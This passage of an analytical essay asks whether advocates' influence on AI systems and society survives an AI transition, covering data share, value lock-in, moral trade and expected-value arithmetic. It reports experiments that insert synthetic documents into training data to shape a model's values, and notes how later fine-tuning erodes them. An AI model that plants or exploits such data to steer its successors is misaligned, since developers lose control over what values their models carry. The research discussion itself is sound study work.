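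Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, which fits what Wei and colleagues found about memory. Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

The experiment is limited evidence about the companies' own systems. The models were small, and the questions were multiple choice. The synthetic documents were unusually targeted, with about 2,800 for each question from the articles. Few advocates could produce 5.5 billion tokens of text, and none could add that text to a company's corpus without the company's consent.

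### Share within a topic

A text's share of the writing on its subject is a more promising measure of its influence than its share of the whole corpus. A model predicts each token from the words before it. When those words describe an AI system deciding whether to deceive its makers, the prediction depends mostly on what the model learned from other texts about AI systems and deception. Football reports and recipes may make up much of the corpus, but they have little bearing on that choice, so they barely affect the prediction.

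In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the filter for text about AI removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining corpus, or about 46 billion tokens. The five billion synthetic tokens added in pretraining were therefore about a tenth of all the text that touched on AI, though only about 1 percent of the whole corpus. The filter caught any document that used certain words, so the amount of text in which an AI system faces a moral choice must be much smaller, and the synthetic documents may well have been most of it.

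Animal advocates' share looks more encouraging than one part in 400 million when it is measured against only the text on their subject. If one token in 100,000 of a 15-trillion-token corpus concerns the treatment of farmed animals, that is 150 million tokens. A group that wanted to supply a tenth of the text on the subject would need to add about 17 million tokens, or roughly 6,700 documents of 2,500 tokens each. This is around one part in 900,000 of the whole corpus. On a narrower subject, such as one supermarket's egg policy, a single Wikipedia section could be a large part of the training text.

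Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training text of three families of open models. On average, only 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents leaned politically left or right. They scored the balance of the text on each of eight policy issues by subtracting the number of documents against from the number in support, then dividing by the sum of the two. The score therefore depends on each side's share of the documents that take a position on the issue. If 80 documents support more welfare spending and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.6, however many documents cover other topics.

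They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements on the same issues, in many different wordings. Across the issues, the average correlation between the balance in the text and the model's stance was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For the model Pythia and its corpus, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

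Xu and colleagues compared eight models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, with documents about the cases in large pretraining corpora and with public opinion. At least 1,500 Americans had given their views on each case in a survey. The models' answers followed the leanings of the documents but did not follow public opinion closely. Only two of the models had trained on exactly the corpus that Xu and colleagues examined, so for the other six they used the closest public substitute.

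These correlations are limited evidence that influence is proportional to data share. Ceron and colleagues compared only eight issues for each model, and they say the link does not establish that changing the text would change the model in proportion. The corpora's stances also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so any model from one of these families would match another family's corpus nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also found that a model's stances closely matched its post-training data, while Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation.

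Share within a topic does not fully determine influence either. Many of the biographies that Wei and colleagues inserted described invented people, so the insertions were practically all the text about those people in both corpora. The model trained on five times as much unrelated text still recalled them less well. Unrelated text seems to weaken what a model has learned, which the next experiment shows more clearly.

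### How later training wore down concern for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to give a model compassion for animals. They wrote synthetic research summaries, policy memos and news articles in which AI systems trained to be helpful and honest naturally develop empathy for other species. They continued training an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta on about 2,500 of these documents, and trained a second copy on about as many questions and answers that expressed concern for animals.

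The researchers gave each model 26 everyday problems, such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes, and another AI system marked whether the answers took the animals' interests into account. They then trained both models further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals and tested them again.

| Later examples unrelated to animals | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap in points |
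|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The share of text cannot explain why 2,500 later examples removed more than four fifths of the gap. The earlier documents came to about five million tokens. If the later examples were about 100 tokens each, they added only 250,000 tokens, and none of them argued against concern for animals. Timing seems to have mattered far more than volume.

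The abstract describes this as an advantage that disappears after 5,000 examples. Both copies had trained on material in favour of animals, so the gap closing shows that the form of the material stopped mattering, but it doesn't show that the compassion was erased.

Another comparison in the same paper suits that question better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of a model on documents about animal welfare and another on documents about urban density, a subject with similar political associations. They then trained both copies on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers. The animal welfare copy scored 55.7 percent and the urban density copy 44.8 percent, an 11-point gap that was unlikely to be due to chance. Training on the animal documents also made answers about people more compassionate, though the documents never mentioned people.

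If the animal welfare copy had started near the 76.8 percent of the earlier experiment, and the urban density copy had scored about 45 percent all along, the gap between them would have begun at 32 points, and about a third of it remained. The two figures come from separate runs, so this is only a rough estimate, but it looks like dilution.

Over longer training, it may not matter whether the effect is shrunk or erased. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations in their post-training, 430 times as many as the 5,000 examples here. If the effect kept shrinking at close to its early rate over that much training, it would become too small to measure, the same result as a reset. On the group's website, Brazilek and Tidmarsh call preserving such effects through the full course of training an open problem.

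But the longer post-training in the other experiment did not have that result, and it is unclear why. Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens and mixed them into pretraining. Both papers cite earlier work suggesting that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, while fine-tuning is easy to undo. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their model lost its compassion because it had already learned to follow instructions before it saw the documents. But in another of their experiments, ordinary instruction training still cut the scores sharply even though the starting model had no such training.

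Their work gives more reasons to doubt that equal amounts of text bring equal influence. Documents that linked compassion to AI assistants had more effect than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. When three different AI systems wrote 1,000 documents from the same template, the models trained on them scored 46.7, 38.4 and 37.3 percent. These results come from one fairly small model, and nobody has yet checked the AI grader against human judges, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

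### What one model passes to the next

Developers replace their models often, so an effect on one model matters after the transition only if something carries it into later ones.

Old text may stay in the corpus, since open developers often reuse each other's collections. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 shares seven datasets with each of two other model families, and Wei and colleagues and Tice and colleagues both pretrained on the same filtered collection of web pages. A document in such a collection can reach many models. Under the 1/N hypothesis, it would still lose influence as the corpus around it grew. If each generation used three times as much text as the last, the document would have a ninth of its original influence after two generations and 1/81 after four. If a developer dropped the collection, the document would lose all its influence on that developer's later models at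 once.

Effects that don't depend on a particular document should be steadier. The corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared had no datasets in common, yet their political stances were nearly the same, because all came largely from the open web. A campaign that changes what large numbers of people write about animals will show up in whatever collection a developer chooses, unlike one that places a single well-made text in one collection.

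Developers also use earlier models to train later ones. Meta trained its one-billion-parameter model both to predict the text and to match two larger models' predictions for each token. Other developers train on documents that earlier models have written. Tice and colleagues used six models to write theirs.

An effect could carry forward without dilution if AI models write training data for their successors. If a model with some concern for animals writes much of its successor's training text, and that successor does the same for the next model, the concern grows along with the corpus, much as a group keeps its share of influence when new influence is divided in proportion to existing shares. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite evidence that models can pick up a trait from another model's text even when the text is unrelated to it. Unwanted traits and indifference to animals would spread in the same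 way.

The carrier might also be a specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. It is tiny compared with a corpus, but the developer may use it to write examples and grade answers throughout post-training, so its influence depends very little on its length. A sentence about animals in a specification could affect every later model for as long as the developer keeps it. That is closer to the reset model, since the next version of the specification will either contain the sentence or not. Brazilek and Tidmarsh seem to have something like this in mind when they say they don't expect companies to use their documents but hope companies will write better ones of their own.

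A change in the method of training could break any of these links. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh followed their documents with ordinary training on example answers, compassion scores fell greatly. The scores held up when they instead used reinforcement learning, in which another model scores the answers and rewards the better ones. So whether the documents had a lasting effect depended on a technical choice that a developer would make for unrelated reasons.

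The order of the training text alone could reduce a source's influence on a model. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers put private information early in pretraining so that the model forgets it. A developer who did this by sorting documents by source might also move Wikipedia or a collection of campaign reports to the front. The next model would then remember much less of that text, even though nobody had deleted it.

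## Does a small share of influence secure a small share of the outcome?

Influence over a parliament or a language model's training text matters only for the results it brings. The fraction kept, k, measures results and can differ greatly from the fraction of influence that remains. In many real decisions, a group can lose most of its influence and still get nearly all the results it got before, or lose a little and get nothing. Some earlier calculations assumed instead that a group with 1 percent of the influence gets 1 percent of what it wants.

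### From influence to results

Suppose animal advocates hold 20 percent of the influence over a country's farming rules when the transition begins. Dilution cuts their share to a tenth of its size, or 2 percent. A reset gives them a one in ten chance of keeping the 20 percent and otherwise leaves them with nothing. If results are proportional to influence, the advocates keep a tenth of their results on average in either case.

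Now suppose the advocates want a single rule and need 5 percent of the influence to get it adopted, much as a party in Germany generally needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament. If dilution leaves them with 2 percent, they get nothing, whereas the reset still gives them a one in ten chance of success. If they needed only 1 percent, they would still get the rule adopted despite the dilution.

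Advocates seldom know where such a threshold lies, so their chance of success rises gradually with their share of influence. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 20 percent, a share of 2 percent is enough one time in ten, and the chance of success grows in proportion to the share. If the threshold is just as likely to lie between 0.2 and 2 percent as between 2 and 20 percent, a share of 2 percent is enough half the time.

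Influence often brings diminishing returns, because a group wins the easiest concessions first. Cage-free eggs cost producers only a little more than caged ones, so advocates with little influence might win a ban on cages, while ending egg farming would take far more. If results grow with the square root of influence, a group left with a tenth of its share keeps √0.1, or about 32 percent, of its results, compared with an average of 10 percent under the reset.

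If each side's chance of winning a winner-take-all contest equals its share of influence, the average result is the same as if the sides had divided the prize in proportion. But a lead often brings further advantages. Suppose each side's chance is proportional to the square of its share, and the advocates face a single rival. With 20 percent of the influence, their chance of winning is 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.8²), or 5.9 percent. With 2 percent, it is 0.04 percent.

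The table gives the results that the advocates keep on average, as a percentage of what their original 20 percent would have brought them.

| How results depend on influence | Share falls to 2% | One in ten chance of keeping 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10% | 10% |
| Threshold at 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Threshold at 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Square root | 32% | 10% |
| Winner-take-all, with squared shares | 0.7% | 10% |

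The philosopher William MacAskill expects AI to move the struggle for power towards the last row. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, because human labour will soon be worthless and those who can spend the most on computing will have access to the greatest cognitive abilities. Smaller matters could still follow the other rows. A government that had beaten all its rivals might grant an undemanding welfare rule to a movement that never had a chance of governing.

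### Trade between groups with different values

A small group might get much of what it wants through trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a collector with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, who could buy most of the Roman coins that bear Julius Caesar's portrait because most owners would rather have the money. People can also trade for moral reasons. In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines moral trade as an exchange between people with different moral views that leaves both sides thinking the world is better, or their moral obligations better satisfied.

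In the largest-scale case Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a small group wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, each side would get nearly everything it wanted.

The egg industry is a smaller example. Going fully cage-free would cost about $800 million. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so if advocates' share of it fell from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, they would still have $3 billion a year. They could pay to get every hen out of her cage if producers accepted the money and the advocates were willing to spend a good part of their income on it.

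Such bargains work best when each side can offer the other something the giver hardly values, or when one outcome satisfies both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society that has plenty of both. Trade achieves much less when each side wants as much as possible of its own favourite thing and values the last galaxy as highly as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that similar groups can be poor trading partners. Two people who worship rival gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

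Two groups with equal resources and insatiable wants of this kind can at best double their results by trading, according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). Much larger gains are possible when many people share a goal that each of them values only slightly, such as ending factory farming. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each, and each person values their own private projects a thousand times as much as the shared goal and cares nothing for other people's projects. If they all switch to the shared goal, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of something worth a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain. Everyone would then use their whole galaxy for a goal that has very little weight in their values.

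That result requires some way of making people contribute, as governments do with taxes, since each person would do better still by letting the others pay. It also depends on people's preferences, since those who always spend a fixed fraction of their income on good causes would not spend more even if everyone else joined in.

So far, great wealth doesn't seem to make people much more generous, even though somebody who already has every comfort loses little by giving money away. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) puts their giving at around $50 billion, or 6 percent of that.

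### Agreeing before anyone has won

An early agreement can turn a winner-take-all contest into a division of shares. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a case where the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. If each side's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same, the winner scores 4 and the loser 0. The gamble is then worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units, so both would prefer it unless one had more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

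On the same scale, a country whose resources fell from 10,000 units to 1,000 would lose only a quarter of its satisfaction. But if a charity cares equally about every hen and spends its money on cage-free housing, losing nine tenths of that money would mean losing nine tenths of what it wanted.

Both sides need to sign the agreement while the outcome is uncertain, and keeping it is harder than signing it. A country that later saw it could win everything would have a strong reason to break the agreement, and no higher authority could punish it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. Nobody has tested either method on anything this important.

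### Threats, rulers and majorities

The ability to bargain also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Even if his share of influence is large, he loses part of it because other people know what he cares about.

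If people carry out even a few threats, they could ruin an otherwise good future. In a footnote, MacAskill supposes that people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If good and bad things weigh equally, the value of the future falls by two percentage points, because that 1 percent does harm instead of good. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the harm comes to 100 points against 99 points of good, and the future has negative value overall. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent such threats. Existing laws punish threats of violence, but it may be impossible to define harmful threats in a way that covers them all.

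Concentrated power defeats small groups more directly. A minority can't sell anything to a ruler who can already take it, and a dictator with bad values has nobody left to trade with, as MacAskill argues in *How to make the future better*. In the example of the million galaxies, a single owner would spend everything on private projects and leave nothing for the shared goals. Spreading power widely doesn't guarantee a good bargain either. A majority can ban something a minority values highly, even if the majority hardly cares about it, as most rich countries do with psychedelic drugs.

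The critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that moral trade matters only if some people both hold the correct moral views and have significant power, which may be unlikely. But such people do not need much power if others would give up little to provide what they want. In that case, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider minorities as small as one in a million, or about 8,000 people today. If people with other values also want ever more resources, however, the minority needs a large share of influence before it can get much, and the objection is strong.

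### How the transition could freeze shares

A group's influence at one particular moment could matter far more than its influence before or afterwards. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that the AI transition could cause a lock-in, a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Societies have kept changing until now partly because their rulers die, cannot choose the next generation's values, and cannot build institutions that faithfully carry out their wishes after death. New technology could remove all these limits.

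A dominant government might train an AI system to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. The government would put this system in charge of the state, or build police and military robots that obey the constitution. It would also keep copies of the system in several places. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still followed their instructions. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's systems would do.

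Immortality would let people hold on to power themselves. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Those who chose to die could design their successors. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their developers, and thinks that parents may one day choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects had been designed to approve of him would not need to spy on them.

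Defence-dominance, where territory is much easier to hold than to conquer, would fix shares most literally. If star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, whether they arrived first or bought their claims at auction. A movement that held 2 percent of the claims at the start would keep its 2 percent, even if it had held 20 percent ten years earlier. MacAskill thinks, without being confident, that star systems are more likely than not defensible, because an attacker would have to cross light years in plain view and the defender could surround the system with dust that destroys fast ships. He adds that fixed territory would not be a lock-in by itself, since ideas could still spread among the owners.

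An equal distribution at the start may not stay equal. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders ended up with most of the wealth.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Those in power could gain permanent control without having the technology for it at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for ten years. They use those years to find ways to secure it for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the point at which medicine extends people's life expectancy faster than they age.

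Under Tarsney's constant yearly rate of nullifying events, every effect ends sooner or later, but if the rate falls quickly enough, some effects can last forever. Suppose the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first ten years, 5 percent in the next twenty, 2.5 percent in the next forty, and so on, with each period twice as long and half as risky as the last. Their chance of never losing power is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ..., or 81 percent. If the risk instead stayed at 10 percent in each period, their chance of still ruling after ten periods, or 10,230 years, would be 35 percent, and it would keep falling towards zero. The leaders have a chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risk falls faster than 1/t, where t is the number of years since they took power.

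### Effects that grow

An effect that survives the transition just before a lock-in could last much longer than it would have without any transition, so k can be greater than 1. Suppose a cage ban would make a difference for another 50 years without a transition. With one, the ban has a 90% chance of being erased and a 10% chance of being enforced by AI systems for 5,000 years. Its expected duration is then 500 years, so the transition makes the ban ten times as valuable in expectation, even though the ban will probably disappear. The 5,000 years add little, though, if the country would have banned cages anyway or stops farming hens.

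MacAskill gives the example of the founders of the United States, who wrote liberal values into a constitution. Those values have lasted in recognisable form for more than two centuries while the country grew more powerful. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforce institutions based on those values, a few eighteenth-century politicians will have influenced the very long-run future in a direction they would have liked. Their share of the world's influence in 1787 would have been a very poor guide to that result.

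Dilution can also magnify an effect if there is a threshold. Suppose a group needs 5 percent of the influence to get a rule adopted, and a campaign raises its share from 20 to 60 percent. Before the transition, the campaign makes no difference to the rule, because 20 percent was already enough. If the transition then cuts the group's share to a tenth of what it was, the group has 6 percent and can still get the rule adopted, whereas without the campaign it would have had only 2 percent.

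Winner-take-all contests magnify the efforts of sides already close to winning. When each side's chance is proportional to the square of its share of influence, one extra percentage point of influence raises an evenly matched side's chance of winning by about two points, but raises the chance of a side with a 2 percent share by only about 0.05 points.

Harms can grow in the same ways. MacAskill thinks that people who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. A lock-in under one of them would preserve cruelties that death or revolution would otherwise end. Designing the next generation might also entrench the moral mistakes of ordinary people, even without a dictator.

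### How likely is a lock-in?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that immortality would produce stable values. He argued that firms, cities and nations can already last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it decays and people keep altering it. Immortal beings could also go on competing with one another, as bacteria do. A lasting lock-in would need one power with stable values to take over the world, which Hanson considered unlikely. He also warned that a central authority strong enough to prevent a premature lock-in might cause one itself.

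The later essay answers part of this. A firm has no perfect copy of its founder to check its present managers against, but a government could reload its original AI system. Countries might also freeze their own institutions, or a treaty between them, without any single power taking over. But this assumes that developers can give a system a goal and verify that the goal lasts, which they cannot yet do reliably. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, one kind of training produced more compassion than another, but a few thousand unrelated training examples removed most of that advantage. A stored copy would help only if the original system had the intended goal.

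MacAskill concedes that he isn't confident any of these events will happen, and that even a dictator might later give up power or have a change of heart. Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds today. If there is a one in three chance that this century settles which it will be, and a two in three chance that it leaves the odds unchanged, the variance will fall by a third on average. It would also fall by about a third if events were certain to move the odds of an excellent future from 50 percent to either 79 or 21 percent.

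The same critique, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, calls his case for lasting effects surprisingly robust, but objects that narrowing the range of futures might barely change their expected value. Immortality, for example, might entrench bad rulers or give people time to learn from their mistakes. This is too strong as a claim about how events will unfold, because expected variance can fall by a third only if the expected value moves up or down along the way, as when 50 percent becomes 79 or 21. The objection does hold against anyone who claims to know in advance which way a particular project will push the outcome. Advocates who have no idea whether their work makes the better or the worse outcome more likely can't count on a k above 1, however long its effects would last.

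## When do erasing and shrinking give different expected values?

Let K be the fraction of an effect that remains after the transition, which nobody knows in advance. K can only be 0 or 1 under a reset, but it can be any value in between under dilution. In both cases, the intervention is worth K × B after the transition.

People who maximise expected value need to know only the average of K, provided that B is the same whatever K is. Suppose K could be k₁, k₂ or k₃, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The expected value is then

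p₁k₁B + p₂k₂B + p₃k₃B = (p₁k₁ + p₂k₂ + p₃k₃) × B

The term in brackets is the average of K, and the same step works for any number of possible values of K. In the reset model, the average is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0, which is q. A 10 percent chance of keeping everything therefore has the same expected value as keeping a tenth for certain. For the egg pledge, with 29 million hen-years at stake, the expected value is 2.9 million hen-years in both cases. It is also 2.9 million if there is a 50 percent chance that nothing remains, a 30 percent chance that a tenth remains and a 20 percent chance that 35 percent remains.

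Anyone who accepts this proof can estimate the average without settling whether effects vanish or shrink. But the proof depends on four assumptions that are easy to miss. Value must rise in proportion to K, which is false if there are thresholds or diminishing returns. The stakes must not depend on K, there must be only one transition, and the person choosing must not mind a high chance of achieving nothing.

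### When the fraction kept depends on the stakes

Suppose a country has a law that protects hens, and two futures are equally likely. In the calm one, AI changes farming moderately, 330 million hen-years are at stake, and half of the law's effect remains. In the other, an upheaval, the country farms ten times as many hens, but a new government abolishes the law.

| Future | B, in millions of hen-years | K | K × B |
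|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 330 | 0.5 | 165 |
| Upheaval | 3,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1,815 | 0.25 | 82.5 |

The law's expected value is 82.5 million hen-years. Multiplying the averages of K and B would instead give 0.25 × 1,815 million, or about 454 million, which is 5.5 times the correct figure.

Multiplying averages amounts to pairing every K with every B. One of those pairs combines the upheaval's enormous number of hens with the calm future's half-surviving law. No such future exists in the example, yet it supplies 91 percent of the 454 million. The general rule is

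average of K × B = (average of K) × (average of B) + covariance of K and B

The covariance is negative if K tends to be low where B is high, and here it is about −371 million. The right value for q or k in the formulas is the true value divided by the average stakes, which is 82.5/1,815, or 4.5 percent, rather than 25 percent.

Animal advocates can also make this mistake in verbal arguments. In *The future will be weirder than that*, Michael Dickens argues that only two futures are plausible, one where AI progress slows down and one where superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. He criticises advocates who predict that AI will solve the technical problems of cultivated meat while today's regulatory hurdles stay in place, because they combine the technology of the second future with the politics of the first. If he is right, a typical campaign has a K near 1 in the first future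 and near 0 in the second, so an average of one half describes neither.

Dickens may be too quick to rule out everything in between, but including a middle future would not remove the error. If the example had a third, equally likely future, with 1,000 million hen-years at stake and a K of 0.2, the true value would be about 122 million and the product of the averages about 360 million, which is still about three times too high.

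The link can also run the other way. If the law lapsed in the calm future and half of it survived the upheaval, perhaps because AI systems went on enforcing it, its expected value would be 825 million hen-years, and multiplying the averages would miss almost half of that. Similarly, Tarsney thinks it natural that the futures in which civilisation is most stable also tend to be those in which it settles space fastest and produces the most value, so treating these factors as independent understates the value of preventing extinction.

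Dilution by newcomers also links K and B, because the same growth can lower K and raise B. Suppose advocates have 1 percent of the influence over a world with 100 farms, which lets them decide how one farm treats its hens. If growth multiplies both the number of farms and everybody else's influence by ten, the advocates have about 0.1 percent of the influence over 1,000 farms, which still lets them decide for about one farm. K has fallen to a tenth and B has risen tenfold, so their effect is unchanged. If this future and one without growth are equally likely, multiplying the average K by the average B gives 0.55 × 5.5, or about three farms instead of one. Applying the lower K to the old number of farms underestimates the effect as a tenth of a farm.

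### When there are several transitions

Vaintrob and West allowed that there might be several transitions. Suppose there are three, and each keeps either 0.9 or 0.1 of the effect, with equal chances. The average fraction kept is 0.5, so if each transition's fraction is drawn independently, the expected fraction left after all three is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent.

But the uncertainty may be about the effect itself, if some effects are robust and others fragile and no one knows which kind a given campaign has produced. The same K then applies at all three transitions. A robust effect keeps 0.9³, or 72.9 percent, and a fragile one keeps 0.1 percent. The average is 36.5 percent, almost three times the figure from the average K. After ten transitions, averaging the two outcomes gives 17 percent, while using the average K gives 0.1 percent.

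On average, 50 percent of the effect survives the first transition, 82 percent of the remainder survives the second, and 89 percent of that survives the third. The surviving share rises because what remains after the first transition comes almost entirely from the robust cases, not because any effect has become sturdier. The average loss therefore gets closer to the loss in the robust cases with each transition.

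Weitzman (1998) proved the general result for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. An economist who is unsure which rate will apply should average the discount factors (the fraction of value left under each rate) rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent a year. Over a century, those rates leave about 37 percent and 0.1 percent of a sum's value, an average of 18 percent, whereas the average rate of 4 percent would leave only 2 percent. As in Tarsney's model, the single rate that would leave the same average falls over time, here towards the lowest rate that anybody thinks possible.

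Economists argued about this result for years because an equally natural way of handling the uncertainty seemed to give the opposite answer. Gollier and Weitzman later showed, in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain*, that the two methods agree once people plan their spending optimally and the probabilities are adjusted for risk, and that the long-run rate still declines to its lowest possible value. The dispute hardly matters for the fraction kept, because the average of K³ is the average amount left after three transitions.

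Weitzman noted that uncertainty about the distant future does not reduce a discount that applies for certain before then. If the first transition will definitely remove nine tenths of an effect, uncertainty about later transitions cannot restore that loss.

He also assumed that a project's payoff does not depend on how the world turns out, the same condition that failed for the hen law. If effects are robust only in the calm future, where 330 million hen-years are at stake, and fragile in the upheaval, where 3,300 million are, the expected value after three transitions is 122 million hen-years. Multiplying 36.5 percent by the average stakes gives 662 million, while the cruder 12.5 percent gives 227 million. Correcting the compounding but ignoring the link between robustness and stakes can therefore give a worse estimate than correcting neither.

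### Reluctance to back a probable failure

The proof also doesn't apply to people who care about more than the average. A donor may hesitate to pay for a project that will probably achieve nothing, even if its average result is high. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call this attitude difference-making risk aversion in *On the desire to make a difference*. Someone who has it prefers a guaranteed difference to a gamble with the same average, where the difference is how much better things go than if that person had done nothing.

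Suppose such a donor's satisfaction grows with the square root of the difference she makes. Dilution gives her a certain 2.9 million hen-years, which yields √2.9, or about 1.7 units of satisfaction. The reset gives her a 10 percent chance of 29 million, which yields 0.1 × √29, or about 0.54 units on average. A certain 0.29 million hen-years would satisfy her equally, so she values the reset at a tenth of the dilution, though their expected values are equal.

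Early benefits reduce the penalty. If the pledge also spares a million hen-years before the transition, she can't end up with nothing. She then values the reset as much as a certain 2.1 million hen-years and the dilution as much as a certain 3.9 million, so the dilution is worth less than twice as much to her as the reset, down from ten times.

The attitude also leads people to spread their donations. Greaves and colleagues imagine Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and thinks that each of two health charities has a 50 percent chance of doing no net good. If the charities fail independently, splitting the money would cut his chance of achieving nothing to 25 percent. But if one AI transition would wipe out the effects of both, the chance stays at 50 percent however he divides the money.

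Greaves and colleagues object that someone who wants the world to be better should care about how good the world is, and that difference-making risk aversion can favour the option that is worse for the world. They show this with a coin toss, where the numbers measure how good the world turns out to be.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

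Option A always improves the world by 10, while option B improves it by nothing on heads and by 21 on tails. The square-root donor chooses A. But A leaves the world with an even chance of 10 or 20, and B with an even chance of 10 or 21, so B is better for everyone except a donor who wants to be sure that she was the one who helped. B resembles a reset because it achieves nothing on heads, but it helps on tails, when the world would otherwise have gone badly.

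Several cautious donors can also do worse together than several bold ones. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves four lives or none. One risky project succeeds exactly when the other fails, so if both donors choose the risky projects, they are certain to save four lives, as many as the two safe projects would save, without doing any harm. Donors to animal causes could make the same mistake if one could back a law that would last only if governments stayed strong, and another could back a pledge that would last only if companies took over from governments. Each might prefer a diluted but certain gain, even though the law and the pledge together were certain to achieve more.

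Greaves and colleagues claim that wanting to be sure of having made a difference isn't pure benevolence. They don't claim that this attitude is wrong in every way. People may want their own lives to have meaning, and that can be a reason for it.

*Better difference-making views* tries to preserve the attitude by changing how people measure a difference. One proposal is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, option A gives 10 or 20 and option B gives 10 or 21. A now improves on doing nothing by 10 for both the worse and the better outcome, while B improves on it by 10 for the worse and 11 for the better, so the cautious donor chooses B.

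Sorting also removes most of the gap between reset and dilution. Suppose other people's work will spare between zero and 1,000 million hen-years, with every amount equally likely and unrelated to what happens to the pledge. A pledge that certainly adds 2.9 million raises every sorted total by 2.9 million. A pledge with a 10 percent chance of adding 29 million also raises the sorted totals by 2.9 million, except near the lowest and highest totals. When one project is small next to everything else that could go well or badly, even a cautious donor who sorts the outcomes has almost no reason to prefer dilution to a reset.

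### Rounding down and multiplying up

In practice, people usually start from a phrase such as "probably gone" or "diluted" rather than from the average of K, and the phrase affects the number they write down. They tend to write zero for an effect that is "probably gone" and a small positive number for one that is "diluted". If the stakes are vast, multiplying them by that small number still gives a large expected value.

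Suppose two analysts agree that, on average, a thousandth of a campaign's effect will remain, with a trillion animal-years at stake, and differ only in whether they call the loss a reset or dilution. The first sees a 99.9 percent chance of failure and enters zero. The second enters 0.001 and gets a billion animal-years, more than thirty times the egg pledge's total of 30 million hen-years.

Vaintrob and West reject the larger figure because they think effects after the transition could about as easily be harmful as good. Their example is an attempt to give today's AI models a strong stance against factory farming. The attempt may fail, later models may not inherit the stance, and there may be no factory farms to oppose. The case for trying anyway is that, if there are any, there could be an enormous number of them.

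Their objection works best when the good and bad possibilities mirror each other. *If you value future people why do you consider near term* gives an example. Any child who might be born could become the next Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose wheat helped prevent famines, or the next Stalin. If we have no evidence that one possible child is more likely than another to become either, those enormous effects cancel when we compare two actions that lead to different births. The post calls this evidential symmetry.

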